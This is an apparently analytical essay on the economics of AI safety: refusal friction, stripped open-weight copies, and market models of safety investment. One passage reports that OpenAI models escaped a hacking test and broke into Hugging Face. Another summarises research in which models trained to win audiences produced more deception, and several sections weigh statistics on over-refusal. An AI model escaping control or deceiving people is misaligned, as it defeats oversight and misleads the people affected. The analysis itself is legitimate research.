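The numbers in this example are invented. The original is worth 100 to every customer before friction and costs 20, while the copy is worth 90 and costs 5. Customers differ only in the friction they face and in the legal and trust costs the copy would bring them.

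| Customer | Friction | Copy's legal and trust costs | Net value of original | Net value of copy | Net value of original without friction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 40 | 79 | 45 | 80 | Stays |
| Security team | 30 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 80 | Leaves because of the safeguards |
| Hobbyist | 10 | 0 | 70 | 85 | 80 | Leaves for the price |

The security team and the hobbyist look the same in the developer's sales figures, but dropping every safeguard would win back only the security team. The hobbyist would return if the price fell below 5. A price cut would not bring back the security team, because even a free original would be worth only 70 to it, compared with 75 for the copy. The team's friction would have to fall from 30 to below 5, so halving refusals of security questions would make the model less careful without winning the team back.

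### How much people mind refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Their votes give a rough idea of how much refusals irritate people. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 of these contests. He trained a classifier to sort responses into ordinary answers, refusals on ethical grounds and technical refusals, such as a model explaining that it cannot look up today's gold price. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

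Voters preferred ethical refusals in 11% of contests when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request and in 7% when it did not. But 70% of the ethical refusals were to requests the tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so not all of these refusals were mistakes. Even so, much of the friction seems to come from refusals that protect nobody, and a developer could remove those without allowing anything dangerous.

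These votes show a strong dislike of refusals, but not whether anyone would change supplier because of it. Voters don't pay for either model and risk no legal trouble by preferring the more permissive one. Ethical refusals also made up only 2.7% of the answers, and a customer who hates refusals but rarely gets one is barely inconvenienced.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring whether users leave by tracking whether they send another message after a refusal. People who make risky requests tend to stop early whatever the model replies, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. But because models' outputs are partly random, the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev therefore compared users who happened to get a refusal with those who happened to get an answer.

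He applied the method to public logs of conversations with 15 models, some of which appeared with more than one group of users. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal reduced the share of users who carried on by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. For Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, the adjustment shrank the raw gap from 21 points to 3, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

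The effect also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky requests. In a similar sample for GPT-3.5, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. People who keep pushing are annoyed, but they haven't gone to a competitor. Kireyev warns that the logs come from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and that abandoning a conversation is not the same as closing an account. His figures support the idea that refusals cause friction, but they don't show how much of that friction leads users to switch.

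The way a model refuses also affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but withheld the details needed to act on it drew less than half the negative reaction of flat refusals. Pasch similarly found that longer ethical refusals, which have more room for reasons and alternatives, won more votes. A developer can therefore keep a safeguard and still reduce the negative reaction to it, although such careful replies may be part of the reason Zhang and colleagues' distilled student models became less safe.

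### Which customers meet refusals

Average figures hide large differences between fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a panel of models on the same biology research requests. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6%, for models including DeepSeek V3.2 and Amazon's Nova Pro, to 94.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Refusals would therefore give a biologist far more reason to switch from Kimi K2.6 than from Nova Pro.

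Closed models in the ranking are also not consistently stricter than open ones. Nova Pro is closed, while Moonshot is known for its open-weight models. A biologist who wants fewer refusals can therefore switch to another ordinary model, as the virologists' platform did, and avoid the legal and trust problems of using a copy with its safeguards removed. The stricter model's developer still loses a customer because of its safeguards.

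Refusals are much rarer in some other sensitive fields. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten conversations, or 1.6%, and Claude Fable 5 refused three. Most of Opus's refusals involved questions about psychiatric medication or requests about patient care written from a clinician's point of view. A clinic might find these refusals exasperating, since they concern its ordinary work. But at this rate, each refusal would have to cause severe problems to outweigh the trouble of vetting a new supplier to handle patients' records.

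### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, safeguards led a legitimate customer to switch AI models. An autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July, and the company wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards prevented them from properly analysing the attacker's commands and exploits. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now known as Z.ai), and ran it on its own computers.

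The safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026). Both submit malicious code and ask what it does. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals for the test, so they had fewer restrictions than the commercial models Hugging Face first used to investigate them.

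Price does not seem to have influenced the choice, and Exame attributes GLM's advantage to control, not performance. Control covers both reasons Hugging Face gave other companies for keeping a capable model ready on their own machines: to avoid being locked out by safeguards and to keep stolen credentials and attack data in-house. The second reason would hold even if no commercial model ever refused. But Hugging Face tried the commercial models first, so that reason alone did not lead it to choose GLM. The refusals were the deciding factor, as they were for the invented security team.

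The case is good evidence that premise 2 can be true of a respectable customer, but weaker evidence that it is true of many. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it could set one up more easily than most companies. It also moved only one task and may have kept its accounts with commercial developers. SC Media reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give approved security professionals access to their most capable hacking models. These programmes could make the models easier for defenders to use without loosening the safeguards on the public versions, though a company under attack may not have time to apply.

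### What buyers pay for

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used the Arena's votes to estimate how much weight people give to answer quality and to refusals, and then calculated the market shares that different moderation policies would produce. The proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares, but they also refused more, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for people making risky requests. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, proprietary developers could gain share.

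That calculation is close to a direct test of premise 2 because it compares the same market with and without the difference in permissiveness. It supports the premise for risky requests. But Arena voters don't pay for the models they choose, and they don't risk legal trouble or a loss of trust. For a business, those may be the largest terms in the inequality.

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many competing models, so switching takes little effort. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of its traffic, measured in tokens, even though they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Nagle reports in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models also took 96% of the revenue. According to MIT Sloan, open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance on release and then caught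 up quickly. Some users stayed with closed models when an open alternative was both cheaper and better.

If price and performance do not explain why customers stay with closed models, plausible reasons include brand, habit and, especially for businesses, reliability, technical support and a supplier who accepts legal responsibility. All of these count against a stripped copy, and together they can outweigh a good deal of friction. The copy should do worse on these counts than the open-weight models in the OpenRouter data, since most of those at least come from an identifiable developer.

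A developer that advertises safety can do well in such a market. MIT Sloan names Anthropic, which promotes its caution to customers, as one of the three companies whose models OpenRouter's users mostly chose. Its prices are also among the highest. Caution has evidently not driven these buyers away, but they may be paying for Claude's coding ability and merely tolerating its refusals.

Measuring what buyers would pay for safety would require offering them the same model at different prices, with and without a particular safeguard. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary study of Arena votes, offers indirect evidence. It estimates that model improvements between July 2024 and July 2025 were worth an extra $37 to $53 a month to the average user, with 61% of the gain coming from intelligence and much of the rest from tone, readability and formatting. Users strongly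 disliked tentative answers, which suggests that ordinary consumers would rather pay to avoid visible caution than to get it. Pasch, however, cites survey research in which people generally support safeguards against harmful content. People may well approve of safeguards in general but resent one that blocks their own request.

Open-weight models have since reached 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open-weight or closed, according to *Competition is a discovery procedure*, a June 2026 blog post by the investor Tunguz. The post may not count models the same way as Nagle and Yue, and OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the whole market when they studied it. Still, a rise from 20% to 69% is too large to dismiss as a difference in counting.

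Permissiveness probably doesn't explain most of the shift to open-weight models. These models were already easy to strip of safeguards in 2025, when closed models still had 80% of the traffic. They were also already cheap. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. The most likely change is in capability, since Tunguz notes that demand for open models jumps when new ones come out. As the capability gap closes, a price gap that used to be too small to make customers switch becomes large enough.

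The shift in spending is also smaller than the shift in traffic. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, their remaining 30.9% of the traffic would bring in about 73% of the revenue. There is reason to expect larger buyers to move slowly. According to Caoui's summary of results from Demirer and colleagues, most firms send the vast majority of their requests to a single model. Such a firm will not move all its work because of a few refusals, though it might keep a second, more permissive model for jobs its main supplier declines.

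### When less safety means better performance

Besides the friction caused by refusals, safety work may make a model less useful at other tasks, for instance by teaching it to hedge. A company that does less of this work could then attract customers with a more useful model, even if none of them had ever had a request refused.

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, built a mathematical model of this possibility. An established company and a newcomer each have a collection of training examples and choose what share, α, to label with the most useful answer. Each labels the rest with the safest answer, then fits a single prediction rule to the mixture. Each wants the best performance it can get without exceeding a limit on safety violations, beyond which its reputation would suffer. The established company has the stricter limit because regulators and the public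 watch it more closely. The newcomer enters the market successfully if it performs at least as well as the established company.

The result is easiest to see with unlimited data. Let G be the average squared difference between the most useful answer and the safest one. The prediction rule then ends up between the two, with:

performance error = (1 − α)² × G

safety violation = α² × G

Suppose G is 1 and the established company's violation must not exceed 0.36. Then α can be at most 0.6, so the company's performance error is at least 0.16 however much data it collects. A newcomer with no safety limit can set α to 1. Its error then falls towards zero as it gathers more examples, so a finite number is enough to get below 0.16 and overtake the established company, even if that company has infinitely many.

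When the established company's data are finite, the newcomer's disadvantage depends on how much data the established company has. In settings based on language models, the newcomer at first has to double its data each time the established company doubles its own. Later, it needs only about 68% more data for each doubling, and eventually it needs no more. The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it comes under similar scrutiny. Halving the difference between the two companies' safety limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, and by about fifteen or more once the limits are close.

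In the inequality for switching, the newcomer's advantage appears as a smaller capability gap. It still counts towards premise 2, because the established company could have kept its customers by relaxing its safeguards. The customers may not know that the newcomer's model works better because of weaker safety.

In the model, though, someone selling a stripped copy gains little advantage. The weights already reflect the developer's compromise, and in FAR.AI's tests, removing refusals left accuracy about the same or made it worse. The advantage goes to companies that train their own AI models, including those that distil a rival's abilities and add little safety training. It also depends on safety and usefulness conflicting. The less they conflict, the less the established company gives up and the more data a newcomer needs. Newcomers also don't always use the freedom they have in the model.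 Kimi K2.6, for example, refused 94.9% of biology requests.

### Models trained to win customers

Competition can also weaken a model's restraint without anyone deciding to loosen its rules. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular version. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

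GPT-4o then checked the models' output for misbehaviour, such as claims about a product that its description did not support. The models had instructions to be truthful throughout. The table gives some of the results for text feedback. The gain in win rate is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and misbehaviour | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
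|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Rates rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. The paper reports these as relative increases, which makes them sound larger than they are. The 14% rise in Llama's deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest relative increase, 188.6% for Qwen's disinformation on social media, is more serious, at about 31 more posts with disinformation per thousand.

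It is less clear whether dishonesty won the audience over. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, and Llama's social media posts became more popular even though they contained less disinformation. Training on popular answers may have made the models' writing more vivid and detailed, with some invented details as a by-product. The researchers checked the added appeal with people in only one case, and confirmed it there. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

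The experiment supports the general idea that rewarding a model for winning customers can erode its good behaviour. It is not evidence that customers seek out permissive models. The simulated shoppers faced a problem of hidden quality, since they did not know which pitches were misleading and would presumably have objected if they had.

### The Pentagon and Grok

Anthropic lost a very large customer in February 2026 in a dispute over its usage rules. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

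Price played no visible part in this. The dispute started over permissiveness, but permissiveness explains the outcome less well. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so the replacement was not obviously more permissive. The order also covered agencies that had no interest in surveillance or weapons, where Claude's limits caused no friction. A buyer that only wanted looser terms would have changed supplier just for the work in question, so the wider ban looks political.

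Some consumers moved the other way, and in the days after the order Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. Claude had not become safer or cheaper that week, so these people were probably rewarding Anthropic's stand or protesting against the government's. Neither movement is much evidence of what customers do when a model refuses them.

Permissiveness mattered more in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexualised images. Mainstream rivals generally refuse such requests, and many also offer free image tools, so price cannot explain why people chose Grok. But these people may not have stopped using a rival chatbot. Someone can keep paying for a stricter chatbot and use Grok only for images that the stricter one refuses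 to make, in which case the stricter developer loses only requests it would have refused anyway.

The inequality also leaves out the legal consequences for the deployer. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, British and European regulators opened investigations, and xAI tightened its rules. The legal consequences fell largely on xAI, while many users probably expected none for themselves. Customers' preferences alone would have kept the feature popular. Governments could change the outcome because xAI is a known company with a business to protect, unlike an anonymous downstream actor who uploads an image model stripped of its safeguards.

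### Where the condition is likely to hold

Permissiveness matters much more in some market segments than in others. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Segment | Friction from safeguards | Legal and trust costs of a permissive model | When permissiveness decides the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses | Low in routine work | High | Rarely; only if refusals block a central task |
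| Security teams | High when they handle real attacks | Moderate | Often, for the blocked task, unless they have approved access to a less restricted model |
| Biology researchers | From almost none to prohibitive, depending on the model | Low for an ordinary rival, higher for a stripped copy | When their present model refuses much of their work |
| Software developers buying through an API | Usually low | Low to moderate | Seldom; capability and price usually decide |
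| Casual chatbot users | Occasional, often over harmless requests | Low | When rivals are about equally good and free |
| Hobbyists running their own models | Moderate | Close to none | Only if the original is cheap enough that they would otherwise use it |
| People seeking forbidden material | Very high | Low unless the law reaches them | Nearly always, but the developer would turn away most of this business |
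| Government agencies | Depends on the use rules | Political as well as legal | When the rules block a planned use and politics does not settle the choice first |

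## How removable safeguards change a developer's return on safety

A developer loses revenue when a security team stops being a customer because its requests were refused, but premise 3 holds only if stripped copies also lower the developer's return on safety. Outsiders can't observe that return, so economists study it with simplified mathematical models in which each company does whatever earns it the most. Such models can show the direction of an incentive under stated assumptions, but not its strength in the real market. Two of the most relevant models give opposite results on whether a weak safety rule can make AI less safe, and neither includes stripped copies.

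### Racing to be first

The simplest model has no customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team's "enmity", *e*, is 0 if it doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

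Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. Adding three competitors therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

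When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the winner's safety as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the lead. If *e* is 0.8, a team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.5. Distillation can help a follower catch up, and if it halves the lead, the team chooses 0.25. Safety would fall this much even if the follower copied every safeguard along with the capability, so the fall comes from the copying rather than from the loss of safeguards.

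Bova and colleagues used the model to study a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms pledged half to causes they valued as much as their own profits, losing would matter half as much to them, and the winner's safety in the example would return to 0.5. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied teams that imitate whichever behaviour is most successful. They found conditions in which careless development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were careful.

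In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team gains from safety only by avoiding its own disaster. An AI company also has customers, who may pay for safety or resent it, and someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model usually isn't racing to build anything. The race model can therefore help explain why close competition is dangerous, but studying premise 3 requires a model that includes a downstream market.

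### When a downstream firm adds safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model for a particular field, such as medicine. The developer moves first and raises the model's safety from zero to β₀. The specialist then raises it to β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀. The finished product earns *r* in revenue for each unit of final safety. The developer gets a share δ of this revenue and the specialist gets the rest.

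Each firm pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that grows with the square of the amount. The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for the developer and the specialist. Their profits, U_G for the developer and U_D for the specialist, are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If *r* = 2, δ = 0.5 and *c*₀ = *c*₁ = 1, each firm earns 1 for every unit of final safety. The specialist adds (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁ = 0.5 units of safety, whatever level it starts from, because adding any more would cost more than it earns. Each unit of safety from the developer therefore raises final safety by one unit. The developer stops at δ*r*/2*c*₀ = 0.5, so final safety is 1.0.

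Now suppose a regulator sets a safety floor of 0.8 for the specialist's product but asks nothing of the developer, and the firms keep the same revenue shares. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.8 itself. This costs 0.64 and earns 0.8, leaving a profit of 0.16, so the specialist stays in the market. The developer makes 0.8 by contributing nothing, compared with 0.75 when it contributed 0.5. It therefore stops contributing, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

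| Rule | Developer's safety, β₀ | Final safety, β₁ | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.8 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 0.8 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floors of 0.6 on the developer and 1.2 on the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Adding a floor of 0.5 on the developer restores final safety to 1.0, because the developer can no longer leave all the work to the specialist. With slightly higher floors on both, each firm earns more than it would with no rule. The rule lets each firm rely on the other to do its part. A non-binding agreement could not achieve this outcome, because the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.5 when its turn came.

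Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist will backfire however the revenue is split, unless one firm takes all of it. But the range of floors that backfire can be narrow. In this example it runs from 0.75 to 1.0, since a lower floor changes nothing and a higher one raises safety. If the developer received only a fifth of the revenue, the range would shrink to 0.9 to 1.0. When a floor backfires, final safety falls exactly to the floor, so a floor just below the unregulated level reduces safety only slightly. In the paper's own example, safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

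The researchers also simulated a version in which the firms invest in both performance and safety. When only the specialist faced a floor, the developer invested in performance and left safety to the specialist.

In the example, each unit of safety earns the developer 1 when there is no floor on the specialist. With the floor, the developer's first 0.3 units earn it nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.8 in any case. The developer's return can therefore collapse because of what happens downstream, as premise 3 claims, but here it collapses because a downstream firm adds safety. The model doesn't allow the specialist to remove safety, and the specialist would have no reason to, because revenue rises with safety.

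### Why another model finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a different result with a similar model. The developer first invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each of several competing downstream firms. The firms add safety of their own and decide how much to sell. If the AI causes an accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, the downstream firm bears the cost. Safety training makes such accidents rarer.

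Competition gives these firms an extra reason to be careful. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. Each firm therefore tends to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Suppose *N* firms sell products whose similarity, γ, runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for interchangeable ones. The model's formulas imply that a firm's incentive to prevent accidents exceeds the industry's by a factor of:

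(2 + γ(N − 2)) / (2 − γ)

For five firms and a γ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If doubling the safety data halves avoidable accident costs, each firm aims for about 53% more safety than would maximize industry profit.

Fiercer competition can also make products less safe, because it reduces profits and each firm's sales, so each firm has less to gain from preventing accidents. In the same example, the firms aim for a level of safety roughly a quarter lower than they would if their products were unrelated. The level that would be most profitable for the industry is also modest, since it doesn't account for harm to anyone who can't make the firms pay for it.

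The developer may spend too little even by that standard. Its safety work helps every downstream firm, but it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose it gets half the gains from each negotiation, charges a fixed subscription, and produces general safety data whose usefulness to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. It then does about a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. As long as the downstream firms are also adding safety, they make up the shortfall, so final safety is no lower, but the industry spends more to reach it.

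A safety floor never lowers safety in this model, although a very strict one can drive firms away from AI or force the developer out of the market. Laufer and colleagues reached a different result, which *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* attributes to their simple cost formula and to the lack of explicit competition and bargaining in their model.

One difference between the models is what downstream firms do when no rule applies. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and lower revenue. A safety floor protects the developer from that loss by forcing the specialist to make up any shortfall. In the other model, downstream firms aim for a particular final level of safety and already make up any shortfall themselves. A floor below that level requires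 nothing more of them, so it gives the developer no new way to shift work onto them.

The other assumption is about when the two sides agree on payment. Laufer and colleagues assume that they set the revenue shares before anyone invests, so the developer can leave work to the specialist without being paid less. In the other model, they negotiate after the developer has invested. If the developer has skimped on safety, the firms offer a lower fee because they know they will have to spend more on it themselves.

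Changing the timing is enough to stop the floor from backfiring in the worked example. Suppose the developer invests first, and the two sides then agree on a fixed fee that evenly splits the revenue left after the specialist's safety costs. The developer again contributes 0.5. The specialist now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it raises the final level to 1.5. Suppose a regulator then sets the specialist's floor at 1.2, again four-fifths of the unregulated level. The developer would earn 0.48 if it contributed nothing and 0.75 if it contributed 0.5, so it has no reason to cut its contribution.

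In practice, a large bank that has to do more safety work may be able to negotiate a lower price, as in the second model, but a start-up paying a published price can only accept it or leave. A weak safety floor on downstream firms is therefore more likely to backfire where customers have little power to renegotiate.

An appendix to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers the case where the downstream firms could use an open-weight model instead. That option lets the firms negotiate lower fees, but it doesn't change the developer's most profitable level of safety, because each extra unit of safety still saves the firms the same amount. The developer's return on safety is therefore unchanged, so premise 3 is false in this case. The result depends on the firms threatening to switch but staying with the developer. If they left, the developer's safety work would benefit fewer paying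 customers.

Neither model represents stripping. In both, downstream firms can only add safety, and they do so because it brings in revenue or prevents accidents they would have to pay for. Someone who runs a stripped copy to write scam emails has neither reason. The second model also excludes catastrophic risks, the harms that would matter most if someone stripped a very capable AI system.

### Keeping customers through price and openness

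A developer that fears losing customers can change its model's price or openness instead of its safety. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies these choices in a two-period economic model. In the first period, an established developer sets a fee and decides how open to make its model, and a deployer adapts the model for its users. In the second, a newcomer offers a competing model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

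Openness covers the documentation, tools and rights that the developer provides, and can include the model's weights. It makes the established model easier to adapt, which encourages the deployer to use it, but some of what the developer publishes also makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt. The deployer's experience benefits the developer, because the deployer learns how the established model behaves and where it fails, and much of that knowledge would be useless with another model.

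The developer's best strategy depends on how much this experience matters. If it matters little, keeping the deployer would cost too much, so the developer opens its model fully and charges a high fee while it can. If experience matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make switching harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use and makes the model more open than in the second case, though not fully open. By the time the newcomer arrives, the deployer has learned enough about the established model to stay with it.

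A rule that requires full openness can therefore do harm, because it may make switching so attractive that a developer with a low fee stops trying to keep the deployer and raises the fee. The deployer then does less to adapt the model, even though adapting it has become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the loss in the first period exceeds the gain from easier switching in the second. A subsidy for deployers can also backfire, because the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and restrict openness too.

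The details of these results depend on the assumptions. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the same work in which the developer could not choose how open to make the model. In that version, partial openness led early deployers to put less effort into adapting the model, which left everyone worse off than if the model had been closed.

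Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so their work does not directly address spending on safety. It bears on premise 3 by showing that competition can change a developer's fee and release policy while its safety work stays the same. It also suggests that stripped copies are harder to compete with than a newcomer's model. In an extension of their economic model, the developer finds it harder to keep a deployer whose experience carries over. A deployer that moves from an open-weight model to a stripped copy of it should keep nearly all its experience, because the copy has almost the same weights.

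Developers of open-weight models can also stop publishing the weights. Xu and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but offered Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own applications and an API. OpenAI, by contrast, added the open-weight gpt-oss models to its closed models. Xu and colleagues cite these examples to show that openness varies, not as evidence that copying caused either decision.

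In Qiu and colleagues' model, a developer gains reputation from openness but loses the chance to charge for access. Developers of the strongest models generally prefer to keep them closed because they can earn enough without much help from specialists. Developers of weaker models need that help, so they open their models at least partly. A regulator can change these choices by penalising models that don't meet its definition of "open source", for instance by exempting only open models from other duties. The developer's costs include managing the safety risks of an open release, but the model has no term for harm done by people who later remove the safeguards. It could therefore show a net benefit from a rule that pushes developers to release weights, even if copies without safeguards did more harm than the openness was worth.

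### Adding stripped copies to the calculation

A small model is enough to show how stripped copies could change the return on safety. Its numbers are invented, and it includes only one developer. The developer chooses *s*, the amount of removable safety in its product, such as trained refusals. The other symbols are:

- *m*, the profit margin on each user before counting what safety is worth to them;
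- *v*, the extra amount each user will pay for a unit of safety;
- λ₀, the share of users lost to copies whatever the developer does about safety, for example because the copies are cheaper;
- κ, the extra share of users lost for each unit of safety;
- *c*, which sets how quickly the cost of safety rises.

With the total number of potential users set to 1, the developer's profit is:

profit = (m + vs)(1 − λ₀ − κs) − cs²/2

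The first bracket is what the developer earns from each user who stays, the second is the share of users who stay, and the last term is the cost of safety. Adding a little more safety earns *v* from everyone who stays but loses the whole margin on the users it drives away. Profit is highest when the gain equals the loss plus the cost of the extra safety, which happens at:

s* = [v(1 − λ₀) − κm] / (c + 2κv)

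If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is 0. The table uses *v* = 1, *m* = 2 and *c* = 1. The return on the first unit is the developer's gain per unit from adding a small amount of safety, starting from none.

| Situation | λ₀ | κ | Return on the first unit of safety | Most profitable safety, s* | Users lost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% | 2.50 |
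| Users leave for reasons unrelated to safeguards | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 20% | 1.92 |
| Safeguards drive some more away | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 25% | 1.75 |
| Safeguards would drive many away | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 1.60 |
| Safeguards persuade users to stay | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 7.5% | 2.23 |

In the second row, the developer loses a fifth of its users to copies, and the best level of safety also falls by a fifth because there are fewer paying users over whom to spread the cost. The developer's return on other improvements, such as a more capable model, would fall in the same proportion, as with any free riding.

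The third row is the case premise 3 describes. Only another 5% of users leave, but the best level of safety falls by 0.3, more than it fell when the first 20% left. This is because the developer can keep some of the extra 5% by weakening its safeguards, but none of the first 20%. The total number of users lost to copies is therefore a poor measure of the pressure to reduce safety. A developer that has lost half its users because copies are cheaper may face less of this pressure than one that has lost a tenth because its model refuses requests.

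At κ = 0.4, users would still pay for a first unit of safety, but the developer would lose just as much from users who left, so it provides none. In general, safety stops being profitable when κ reaches *v*(1 − λ₀)/*m*. A wider margin *m* lowers this threshold because the developer loses more profit with each user who leaves. At κ = 0.1, doubling the margin from 2 to 4 would lower the developer's most profitable level of safety from 0.50 to 0.33.

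The last row reverses premise 3. A negative κ means that more users stay because of safety than leave because of it. This might be true of banks and hospitals that worry about what else someone changed in a stripped copy. Safety work then helps the developer stand out from the copies, and its best level of safety is higher than it would be without them.

Nobody has measured κ, and neither Kireyev's study of refusals nor the OpenRouter figures can give its value. Judging by the evidence on different groups of customers, κ is probably near zero or negative for regulated businesses and positive for security teams and some biologists. The calculation should exclude people whose accounts the developer would close anyway.

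A developer can also reduce κ without weakening protection against harm, by making its model refuse fewer harmless requests. If this cut κ from 0.1 to 0.05, the developer's best level of safety would rise from 0.50 to 0.64. More accurate refusals would therefore raise the return on the developer's other safety work.

### Making the developer pay for stripped copies

Suppose a court or regulator charges the developer an amount *L* for every user of a stripped copy, and that everyone lost to copies uses a stripped one. A user who leaves now costs the developer both the lost margin and *L*, so *m* + *L* replaces *m* in the formula for the best level of removable safety:

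s* = [v(1 − λ₀) − κ(m + L)] / (c + 2κv)
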